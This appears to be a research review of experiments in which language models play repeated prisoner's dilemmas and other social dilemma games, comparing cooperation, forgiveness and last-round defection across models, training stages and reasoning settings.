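Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, with 100 repetitions of each game. The opponents cooperated at random, with probabilities ranging from 0% to 100%. The prompt included the last ten rounds and an instruction to get as many points as possible in the long run.

Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents who cooperated in up to 40% of rounds, but its cooperation rose steeply once opponents cooperated in 60–70% of rounds. GPT-3.5 changed more gradually. It still cooperated in 20–40% of rounds with mostly hostile opponents, and it didn't fully cooperate even with an opponent who always did. Both models were especially forgiving when the opponent defected in less than 30% of rounds. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with an opponent who never defected, but cooperated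 in fewer than 30% of rounds with any other opponent.

A random opponent's moves don't depend on the model's, so cooperating never earns the model more points. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 therefore gave up points by cooperating with friendly opponents, although they could not have known at the start that their moves had no effect. Grim trigger describes Llama 3's play better than "exploitative", the label Fontana and colleagues use, because an exploiter would have defected against the opponent who always cooperated. Their statistical matching also selects grim trigger. Against an opponent who defects 10% of the time, a grim player meets its first defection after about ten rounds on average and defects from then on, so it cooperates in only about 10% of a 100-round game.

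Two features of the paper limit what we can conclude from it. Its "forgiving" score penalizes a player who keeps defecting after the opponent has returned to cooperation, so tit-for-tat scores well, even though tit-for-tat's forgiveness rate is zero under this report's definition. The comparison with people relies on strategies that earlier experiments found among human players, and no people played against these random opponents.

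GPT-4 was much less forgiving. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested it along with Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models in games of ten rounds. One opponent was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected in all the rest.

This result held when the researchers changed the order and names of the options, the cover story, the length of the game and the stated goal. The rate of mutual cooperation stayed at or below 10% in all but two of the variations, both of which replaced points with coins.

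The payoffs were 8 each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and 10 and 0 when only one player defected. After losing the first round, GPT-4 could have cooperated nine times and earned 72 points, leaving the opponent with 82. It defected nine times instead, earning 90 and leaving the opponent with 10. The opponent was a program that never retaliated, so defecting was also the most profitable choice, and we can't tell from this match alone whether GPT-4 was holding a grudge or maximizing its points. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which is the best possible play.

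When GPT-4 was told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again after a defection. The same information makes people more forgiving too. GPT-4's refusal to cooperate after a defection therefore depended on how it could interpret the defection, even though rewording the rules hardly affected it.

Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when they varied the chance of another round. A model that ignores the end of the game may cooperate in the last round only because it cooperated in the round before.

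### Twenty-five models

Affonso's battery, published in April 2026, contains 51,906 games played by 25 models from seven developers. The models differed little in tasks such as coordinating on the same option, where success rates ranged from 62% to 85%, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These rates pool ten games, although some of the paper's figures label them as prisoner's dilemma rates. The ten are four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, a commons game in which overuse destroys a shared resource, a game in which diners split a restaurant bill equally, and a game about a bar that is only worth visiting if it isn't crowded. Even the four prisoner's dilemmas differ in what cooperation achieves. One raises the temptation payoff from 5 to 7, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points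 a round, more than the 3 they would get from steady cooperation.

The table shows some of the models. Its last column is calculated from Affonso's counts of how often each model faced a cooperative or a selfish move.

| Model | Opponents | Cooperation rate (%) | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) | Rounds following cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Fixed strategies | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 72 |
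| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fixed strategies | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | 71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strategies and models | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Fixed strategies | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | 67 |
| GPT-4.1 | Fixed strategies | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | Strategies and models | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | Fixed strategies | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 66 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Strategies and models | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 50 |
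| Ministral 14B | Strategies and models | 37.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Strategies and models | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Strategies and models | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | 32 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Strategies and models | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 31 |

Claude Opus 4.6 is the most cooperative model in the battery, but its play is close to tit-for-tat. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player cooperated and 4.5% of the time (8 of 179 opportunities) after the other player defected. One of the paper's figures illustrates Opus 4.6 with one of the rare responses in which it cooperated after the other player defected.

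Models in the middle and lower part of the table, such as Ministral 14B and Llama 3.3 70B, have the highest forgiveness rates. This doesn't mean they are kinder, because a model whose moves depend little on the other player's last move will often cooperate after a defection by chance. Random play would score 50%, higher than any model in the table. Llama 3.3 cooperated more often after defection than after cooperation, so an opponent would do better by defecting against it.

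Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders" and the larger Claude models "strict reciprocators", mainly because the Gemini models forgive less than 3% of defections. But Gemini 3 Pro differs very little from Opus 4.6. It cooperated after 5 of 181 defections, three fewer times than Opus 4.6 did. GPT-4.1 forgave even less often than Gemini 3 Pro but is grouped with the reciprocators. The distinction is better supported for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which forgave 0.3% of 1,875 defections and 0.4% of 243, respectively.

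After an opponent cooperated, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 15 percentage points less often than Opus 4.6, which could reflect a grudge. But Gemini 3 Pro also always defected in the last round, regardless of earlier play, and this lowers the same rate. If we exclude the last round and assume that opponents cooperated just before it about as often as before other rounds, Gemini's rate rises to roughly 87% and Opus's to 94%. Last-round defection therefore accounts for about half of the gap.

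### The last round

The next table shows how often models cooperated at the start and at the end of the battery's ten-round games.

| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
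| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is what a selfish player should choose against tit-for-tat. A user who saw only rounds one to nine might well mistake the model for a prosocial one.

Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of 72 last rounds (57%). It seems to have kept applying the same rule to the end, cooperating with opponents who had just cooperated and defecting against the rest. Over all rounds, it cooperated only 8 times after an opponent's defection, so at least 33 of those 41 last-round choices followed a cooperative move. The rate is as low as 57% mainly because many opponents were defecting by then.

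Affonso interprets this as the model valuing cooperation for its own sake, and points to explanations that mention fairness and mutual benefit even in round ten. He concedes that the models may not apply backward induction to these games. The last round makes no difference to GPT-4's play, so this is a serious alternative. Asking the model before its last move whether the opponent can still respond would help separate the two interpretations. If it answers correctly and cooperates anyway, it hasn't overlooked the end of the game.

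The larger sacrifice is easy to miss because it is spread across the whole game. The larger Claude models cooperated in every round with an opponent that always cooperated, and so scored 20 points less over ten rounds of the standard game than they would have by always defecting. A cautious selfish player might also cooperate at first, since it can't know that the opponent will never retaliate, but it would have no such reason in the last round, when retaliation is no longer possible.

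Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues. Its drop to 32% suggests that much of the difference between that result and its 69% average is a response to repetition. The instruction to maximise points, and perhaps the different mix of games, must explain the remaining gap of about 30 percentage points.

### Who the models played against

The sixteen mostly smaller models in the battery played one another, themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials per combination. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, once per combination. The main ranking lists both groups together.

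Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 show how much this matters. Haiku's cooperation rate is 32 percentage points lower, which Affonso takes as a sign that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models. But half of Haiku's rounds followed a defection, compared with 28% of Opus's. If Haiku had met cooperative moves as often as Opus did, its conditional rates imply a cooperation rate from round two onwards of

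$$0.72 \times 68.5\% + 0.28 \times 5.1\% \approx 51\%.$$

Opus's actual rate over those rounds was 68%, so the gap shrinks to 17 points. Giving Opus the opponents that Haiku faced shrinks it to 12 points. About half of the difference between the two models therefore comes from their different opponents.

This correction goes a little too far, because a player's own moves partly determine how its opponents play. Against tit-for-tat, for example, a model that defects early will meet more defection later. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 both faced only fixed strategies, yet 53% of GPT-5.3's rounds followed a cooperative move by the opponent, compared with 66% of GPT-5.4's. The right adjustment for Haiku and Opus is between zero and the full 15–20 points.

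The two groups probably also played different mixes of games. Thirteen fixed strategies were written for the prisoner's dilemma and only a few suited every game, so the frontier models' averages are probably weighted toward the prisoner's dilemma. These averages are also less precise because each combination was run only once. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 64% to 79%, and the top four models, all from Anthropic, are indistinguishable.

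None of this changes the top and bottom of the ranking, but the order in the middle is much less certain. If its opponents cooperated as often as Opus's did, GPT-5 Nano would still cooperate less than 2% of the time.

### Developers and versions

Affonso concludes that the developer is the best predictor of how cooperative a model is. The four larger Claude models from this period support this, with cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5%, but knowing that a model comes from OpenAI or Google helps little in predicting its rate. OpenAI's models range from 1.5% to 53.7% and Google's from 8.3% to 56.8%. These spreads are larger than the differences between the developers' averages, which are 55% for Anthropic, 32% for Google and 28% for OpenAI. Once Affonso removed the Claude models, explanations from the same developer's models were also no more alike in wording than explanations from different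 developers' models.

Cooperation also changed from one version to the next, in opposite directions at the two companies. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. The 33-fold decline reported in the paper compares GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 Nano, which is in a smaller size class. Among the Mini models alone, the decline is eightfold. In Google's Flash series, cooperation rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% for Gemini 3. These models all played in the same group, so differences in opponents can't explain the trends.

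The larger models don't follow the smaller models' trends. Against fixed strategies, GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7% of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0% and GPT-5.4 48.4%. Cooperation therefore fell and then partly recovered across OpenAI's large models, while it declined across its small ones. At Google, the rate fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although it rose across the Flash models.

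Developers have released newer models since Affonso collected these data. Rates have shifted by 20 to 30 percentage points between neighbouring versions, so the published rate for one version is a poor guide to the next. Anyone who plans to rely on a model's disposition should measure it again after every update.

### Forgiving a first offence

A forgiveness rate combines two situations. In one, the model cooperated and the other player defected. In the other, both players defected, and forgiving would mean being the first to cooperate. A long run of mutual defection adds many rounds of the second kind, so a model that usually forgives a first defection can still have a low rate.

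Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, counted the two situations separately. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which language models competed against classic strategies. More successful players gained copies in the next phase. In the final tournament, three small models faced one another, a random player and a program that estimates its opponent's strategy.

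| Model | Cooperation after being exploited (%) | After mutual defection (%) | After exploiting the other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 62.6 | 39.7 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.3 | 16.3 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1 | 15.1 | 15.9 |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini forgave exploitation much more often than they broke out of mutual defection. A single forgiveness rate would not have shown this difference, so Opus 4.6 may forgive a first offence more often than its 4.5% forgiveness rate suggests.

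The round-by-round data make that unlikely. Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round, so any opponent who defected in that round was exploiting it. It then defected in 21 of 72 second rounds, probably mostly in response to a first-round defection. Even if all 8 of its forgiving moves came in the second round, it retaliated more often than it forgave.

The opponents also affect forgiveness. GPT-4o mini forgave exploitation 47% of the time in the final tournament but only 16–19% of the time in two earlier ones that contained all ten classic strategies. Gemini 2.5 Flash forgave it 2–3% of the time in those earlier tournaments. A player has more reason to cooperate again after being exploited by a usually cooperative partner than by a habitual defector, so a forgiveness rate conditioned only on the previous round still depends on the opponent.

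Payne and Alloui-Cros also varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and told the models this chance. A selfish player facing tit-for-tat should cooperate when the chance is 10% or 25%, because another round is likely enough, but defect when it is 75%. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85%, 77% and 2% of its moves at these three levels, and GPT-4o mini in 88%, 87% and 96%.

The prompt asked both models to maximise their total score, so GPT-4o mini was not following its instructions. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75% chance that the game would end, then recommended cooperating because this could build trust if the game continued. Each condition ran only once, and GPT-4o mini made 194 moves in the 75% tournament before the selection rule eliminated it. The difference between it and Gemini is still too large to attribute to chance.

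In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people cooperated more with a fixed partner, whom they would meet again, than with partners who changed from round to round. The open models cooperated slightly less with a fixed partner. Falcon, Gemma and Qwen played almost the same move throughout both conditions, so their cooperation rates could hardly change between them.

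### Strategies written in advance

A researcher can ask a model to write down a complete strategy and turn it into a program, instead of asking for one move at a time. This avoids errors in reading a long record of moves and lets the researcher test the strategy against any opponent.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. In matches of 1,000 rounds, the neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Both kinds usually opened with cooperation and then played something close to tit-for-tat, and they cooperated with each other in nearly every round.

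Willis and colleagues suggest that the models either can't distinguish neutral from cooperative play or have a cooperative bias. A simpler possibility is that, in a match this long, a strategy like tit-for-tat also makes sense for a player who cares only about points, so a competent neutral strategist should write something similar. The aggressive strategies did poorly against a set of human-written programs, which supports this reading.

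Without noise, the cooperative strategies of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 3 points a round. When every move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite, GPT-4o's strategies averaged 2.62 against one another with the basic prompt, and Claude's averaged 2.07. For comparison, two players who always intend to cooperate each average 2.89 under the same noise. Two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25, because each accidental defection sets off a chain of retaliation and all four combinations of moves become equally common. Claude's strategies were therefore cooperative but so unforgiving that under noise they did worse than tit-for-tat.

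The average for Claude's cooperative strategies rose to 2.51 when the prompt described the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation. A hostile move is easier to read as a mistake in a real negotiation, and GPT-4 similarly became more forgiving when Akata and colleagues mentioned mistakes.

The approach can also avoid the problem of unequal opponents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They ran each strategy against all 5,461 possible histories of a seven-round game with three other players, so every model faced the same ones.

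The instructions asked for either a collective or a selfish strategy, using four synonyms for each. In the public goods game, Claude's strategies cooperated 68% of the time under the collective instruction and 8% under the selfish one. The figures were 67% and 9% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39% and 14% for Gemini. Gemini's collective strategies came closest to a rule of cooperating only if all three other players had just cooperated, while Claude's and GPT-5.4 Mini's resembled a rule that requires only one cooperator.

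These percentages mostly reflect the last round, because the number of possible histories quadruples with every round and three-quarters of the 5,461 cases fall in the last one. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than those of the other models in every round except the last, but its overall figure barely shows this. Anyone who adopts this method should average within each round first and then across rounds.

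The experiment had no neutral instruction, so it doesn't show what these models would do by default. Changing a single word in the instructions, from "collective" to "selfish", changed cooperation in the public goods game by 25 points for Gemini and by about 60 for Claude and GPT. Under the same instruction, the three models were never more than 29 points apart.

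## How training, reasoning and model version change the disposition

According to Affonso, chat models play generously because developers train them to be considerate. If that is right, a base model should cooperate less than the chat model made from it. Outsiders can't check this for Claude or GPT, whose base models aren't public, but they can for several families of open models that include a saved copy from each stage of training.

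### Seven families at three stages

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of each of seven small open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, a version also trained on demonstrations of good answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Comparing versions within a family keeps the original text training the same, which a comparison between developers can't do.

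The models played seven games with 84 payoff settings. In repeated play, copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round, instructed the model to earn the most points in the long run, and included either the last two rounds or the last forty. The table gives average cooperation rates with forty rounds visible, except for the traveler's dilemma, where it gives the average claim on a scale from 0 (the lowest and most selfish) to 100.

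| Game | Cooperative move | Base model | After demonstrations | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Put one's unit in the pot | 58 | 38 | 37 |
| Commons | Take less of a shared resource | 65 | 31 | 23 |
| Donation | Pay so that two others each gain | 54 | 14 | 10 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Pay for a benefit everyone gets if anyone pays | 76 | 47 | 40 |
| Assurance | Join a project that pays only if enough others join | 87 | 76 | 78 |
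| Traveler's dilemma | Claim a high amount | 40 | 67 | 62 |

The base models cooperated more than both later versions in every game with two options, including a trust game that the table leaves out. They cooperated less only in the traveler's dilemma. Post-training thus seems to have made these models less cooperative, the opposite of what Affonso's explanation predicts.

A lower cooperation rate here doesn't necessarily mean less concern for others. When there is a 99% chance of another round, even a selfish player should cooperate with partners who reciprocate, so some of the missing cooperation is bad play. In the public goods and donation games, where every contribution adds a fixed amount to the group's total, the later versions also earned fewer points on average than the base models.

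### What the base models were doing

In the donation game, a donor pays a cost and two other players each receive a benefit. Liu and colleagues varied the total benefit from 1.1 to 2.4 times the cost, and the base models' average cooperation rate stayed between 53% and 54%. The results for individual models show that this average reflects neither a firm preference for giving about half the time nor random choice.

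| Base model | Donation (%) | Public goods (%) | Assurance (%) | Traveler's claim (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 4 |
| DeepSeekMath | 96 | 99 | 99 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 | 89 | 99 | 99 | 27 |
| Mistral | 48 | 48 | 73 | 32 |
| InternLM2 | 42 | 37 | 41 | 36 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 10 | 96 | 86 |
| Qwen3 | 1 | 16 | 100 | 58 |

Three models in the table nearly always give, two give a little less than half the time, and two almost never do, so none gives 54% of the time.

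SmolLM2 chose the cooperative move at least 99% of the time in all five games where every player has the same two options. In the traveler's dilemma, it nearly always made the lowest claim, which is the selfish one. Concern for others can't explain both results, but a habit of picking the first option can if the prompts list the cooperative move first and the claims in ascending order. DeepSeekMath and Llama show a weaker form of the same pattern.

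InternLM2 came closest to choosing at random, with rates between 36% and 44% in all five of those games and almost no response to the payoffs. The choices of OLMo 3 and Qwen3, the two most recent of the seven base models, depended on the payoffs before any post-training. Both models mostly defected in the donation and public goods games, where defecting always pays more in the current round, and nearly always joined the assurance project, where joining is best if the others join too. As the cost of volunteering rose from an eighth to seven-eighths of the benefit, OLMo 3's volunteering fell from 83% to 30%. But the two models' choices weren't consistently selfish. In the commons game, OLMo 3 held back about 48% of the time, although taking more always pays more in the current round.

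The three habitual cooperators account for much of the apparent effect of post-training. In the public goods game, average cooperation fell by 21 points between the base models and the versions trained on preferences or rewards. But in the other four families, the final version cooperated more than its base model, by 20 points on average. In the donation game, leaving out the same three families shrinks the fall from 44 points to 10. Removing the families with the highest starting rates is bound to make post-training seem to reduce cooperation less, so these figures aren't the true effect either. But they show that the sign of the public goods result depends on three base models that hardly responded to the payoffs.

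Post-training more clearly changed how models respond to incentives. As the return on a public goods contribution fell from 0.8 to 0.4 units, fitted cooperation dropped by 3 points in the base models and by about 10 points in both later versions.

### Two visible rounds or forty

Liu and colleagues call a fall in cooperation when a model can see more past rounds the "memory curse". Averaged over the six two-option games, showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by 1.2 points in the base models, 8.1 points after training on demonstrations and 10.9 points after preference or reward training. Cooperation fell in all seven model families at both later stages. Most of the difference from the base models was present after training on demonstrations. With only seven families, the further 2.8-point drop after the last stage cannot be distinguished from zero.

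One likely mechanism is that a longer record keeps old defections visible. Suppose a player cooperates only while the record shows no defection by either of its two partners, and each partner defects by accident 2% of the time. The chance of a record with no defections is 92% over two rounds (four partner moves, $0.98^4$) but 20% over forty rounds (eighty moves, $0.98^{80}$). When the player stops cooperating, its own defections appear in its partners' records and can lead them to stop too.

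A model that always picks the same option can't lose cooperation when it sees a longer record, which also partly explains why the average effect in base models is small. Only two base models cooperated less with the longer record, InternLM2 by 7.6 points and Qwen3 by 6.0. After preference or reward training, InternLM2's loss shrank to 2.8 points and the loss in Qwen3's family grew to 19.7. In the remaining five families, post-training seems to have created the loss.

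In self-play, changing the model also changes its partners, so each version creates its own history. To get around this, Liu and colleagues gave the later versions saved records from earlier public goods games and asked for a single decision, once with the record visible and once with it hidden. When the prompt described a likely next round, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after training on demonstrations and by 22 after preference or reward training. So the past rounds themselves reduce cooperation, although hiding them also shortened the prompt. When the prompt announced a final round, showing the record lowered average contributions by 16 and 12 points, but model families varied so much that neither result is reliable.

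### One decision or two hundred rounds

The evidence on preference and reward training seems to fit Affonso's explanation better when a model makes only one decision. In one-shot public goods games, versions with this training contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than versions trained on demonstrations alone. The 95% interval, based on seven model families, runs from about 2 to 15 points.

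The advantage disappeared over 200 rounds, where the same versions contributed 0.8 points less often. That average combines changes in opposite directions. Preference training raised cooperation in the repeated public goods game from 54% to 89% in the Mistral family, while reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered it from 36% to 4% in the DeepSeekMath family. The result was most consistent in the volunteer's dilemma, where the last stage of training compared less favourably in repeated play than in a single decision for all seven families.

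One-shot and long tests therefore can't substitute for each other. A one-shot test could make a model look more cooperative than it is in long games, and a long test could miss a real tendency to give.

Another test varied only what the prompt said about the future. In the commons game, replacing an announced final round with a 99% chance of another round raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 points after training on demonstrations and 25 points after preference or reward training. A player should respond this way if it understands that restraint now can bring restraint later. In the public goods game, the average hardly changed. In the traveler's dilemma, mentioning a future lowered claims by 13 points, making the models less cooperative.

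Liu and colleagues followed one model family through seven stages of training, from the Qwen3 base model to the finished Nemotron-Cascade. The figures are averages over the six two-option games.

| Training completed | One decision (%) | Forty rounds visible (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 58 | 54 |
| Demonstrations | 39 | 46 |
| Human preferences | 51 | 39 |
| Following explicit instructions | 66 | 56 |
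| Mathematics | 63 | 58 |
| Programming | 60 | 56 |
| Software repair | 60 | 54 |

The finished model cooperates in repeated play about as often as the base model, roughly 54% of the time, but the rate fell and rose by more than 15 points during training. The largest increase came from rewarding answers that obey explicit constraints, such as a required format, which has no obvious connection with kindness. At the same stage, the model's repeated play in five of the games almost stopped responding to how much payoff the model would lose by cooperating.

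Even a comparison within one model family can't isolate the effect of training on considerate answers, because each training stage changes several things at once. Demonstrations also teach a model to follow the prompt's instruction to seek points, to read a payoff table and to answer as an assistant would. An experiment could isolate the effect by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and removing the considerate answers from only one of the training sets.

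### Reasoning before the move

A second common explanation is that models cooperate when they answer immediately and defect when they reason first. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) took this idea from experiments in which people cooperated more when they had to decide quickly, though psychologists still dispute that finding.

The first experiment put GPT-4o in a public goods game with four players. Each player had 100 points and either contributed all of them or kept them. The experimenters doubled the pot and shared it equally, so a player who contributed lost 50 points and the other three gained 150 in total. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When the prompt made it write fifteen reasoning steps first (chain-of-thought prompting), it contributed in 33. Most of the drop had occurred by five or six steps.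 In a separate test, GPT-4o answered, reread its answer and decided again. This reflection lowered its contribution rate to about 40%.

In one printed five-step example, the last step mentions maximising self-interest. GPT-4o may therefore have assumed that a payoff problem calls for maximising self-interest, a goal the experimenters hadn't specified. If so, reasoning would change how the model understands the task as well as how well it calculates. The prompts also left open whether the players would meet again, so defecting wasn't clearly the best selfish choice.

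Li and Shirado then compared models with and without built-in reasoning in six games, with 100 trials for each combination. The first three columns of the table measure giving. In the last two, the model could pay to take 30 points from a player who had given nothing back after receiving its gift (second-party punishment) or who had taken points from a third player (third-party punishment). Each cell shows the percentage without reasoning, then with it.

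| Models compared | Dictator gift | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperates | Public goods, contributes | Second-party, punishes | Third-party, punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
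| Qwen3-30B, thinking off and on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

Giving fell in every model family and every game, but the size of the fall varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas with extended thinking, while DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 without any built-in reasoning. Reasoning is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for defection.

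The Claude and Qwen rows are the cleanest comparisons because each shows what is sold as one model with reasoning on and off. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models whose training may differ in other ways. Turning reasoning on took Qwen from 100 cooperative choices to none and Claude from 100 to 96. It is plausible that reasoning helps a model find the move that earns it the most, and that other parts of its training determine whether it makes that move.

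"Greed" is also too strong a word for some of these results. In the dictator game, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude gave away 28–32% with reasoning, close to the human average of 28.3%. Without reasoning, all three gave well above that average. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, every reasoning model except Claude cooperated far less than people do.

Costly punishment fell too, though less consistently. With reasoning, models in all five families punished less often when they were the injured party. In the third-party game, where the model watches two others, punishment fell in three families and rose slightly in DeepSeek and Claude. In the ultimatum game, models named the lowest offer they would accept. With reasoning, DeepSeek's minimum rose from 10% to 22%, while Qwen's fell from 28% to 21%. Less generous models weren't reliably harsher or more lenient toward others' selfishness.

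### Groups of reasoning models

In Li and Shirado's last experiment, groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds, without knowing how long it would last. Groups of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of o1 earned 740. Each contribution of 100 points produces 200, a net gain of 100 for the group, so full cooperation would earn 4,000 over the whole game. The earnings therefore correspond to contribution rates of about 98% and 19%. They show how many points the difference in cooperation was worth, but they aren't separate evidence of it.

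In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, yet groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. In Li and Shirado's groups with two copies of each model, cooperation began at 57.5% and ended below 50%, because GPT-4o's contributions fell by more than o1's rose. Someone who chose a model by its earnings in mixed groups would pick o1, even though groups made up entirely of o1 earned the least.

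In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave groups a way to enforce contributions. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens per player in each round and a multiplier of 1.6. Before contributing, each player chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on sanctions. Each token spent either rewarded another member with one token or fined them three. The prompts did not give the players a goal.

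| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Free riders (%) | Joined the sanctioning group (%) | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 100 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 98 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 28 | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 48 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 43 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 100 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 | 70 | 37.0 |

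The reasoning models contributed less than every conventional model in the experiment, and over half of the choices by both o1 models were free riding, defined as contributing at most 5 tokens. In the human experiment that this one replicates, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as Llama.

Within o3-mini, however, contributions rose with reasoning effort, from an average of 9.3 tokens at low effort to 12.6 at high effort. At high effort, 66% of choices were contributions of at least 15 tokens and 30% were free riding, so the model moved from middling contributions toward the extremes. Its groups still earned only 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned in the sanctioning group if everyone had contributed nothing and spent nothing on sanctions, so fines must have wiped out much of the gain from contributions.

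The conventional models mostly used rewards to sustain cooperation. GPT-4o issued no fines, whereas people fined more often than they rewarded. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94% of its tokens here but cooperated in only a fifth of its decisions in Affonso's battery, so it is risky to infer a stable disposition from any one game.

Reasoning models are trained heavily on mathematics and programming, but this training doesn't seem to destroy cooperation by itself. Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation rate with forty visible rounds stayed between 54% and 58% through all three of its technical training stages, and its one-shot rate fell by 6 points. This evidence comes from a single family of 8-billion-parameter models, and the DeepSeekMath result suggests the opposite. The selfish play of o1 and Qwen could come from the reasoning they do when deciding, from other parts of their training, or from both.

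### Predicting people is another matter

A chat model whose play differs from people's may be less human-like without being more prosocial. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled 25.9 million responses by 208,021 participants in psychological experiments and measured how much probability models gave to the responses participants had made. In almost every comparison, base models gave these responses more probability than their post-trained versions did.

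Post-training made models slightly worse at predicting people, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, the loss grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, because the base models kept improving while post-training took away more of the gain. The loss isn't inevitable, since further training on human experimental data improved predictions by 0.28 standard deviations, including on tasks outside that training.

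Most of these experiments don't involve sharing or cooperation, so the result can't show whether post-training makes a model generous. But it is evidence against using a chat model's move to estimate what a person would do.

In strategic games, whether post-training helps a model predict people's choices depends on whether the players have a history. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and repeated matrix games. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's in 22. In one-shot games with two options per player, the post-trained models did better in about four times as many comparisons as the base models. They also did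 better in the first round of the longer games, before there was any history.

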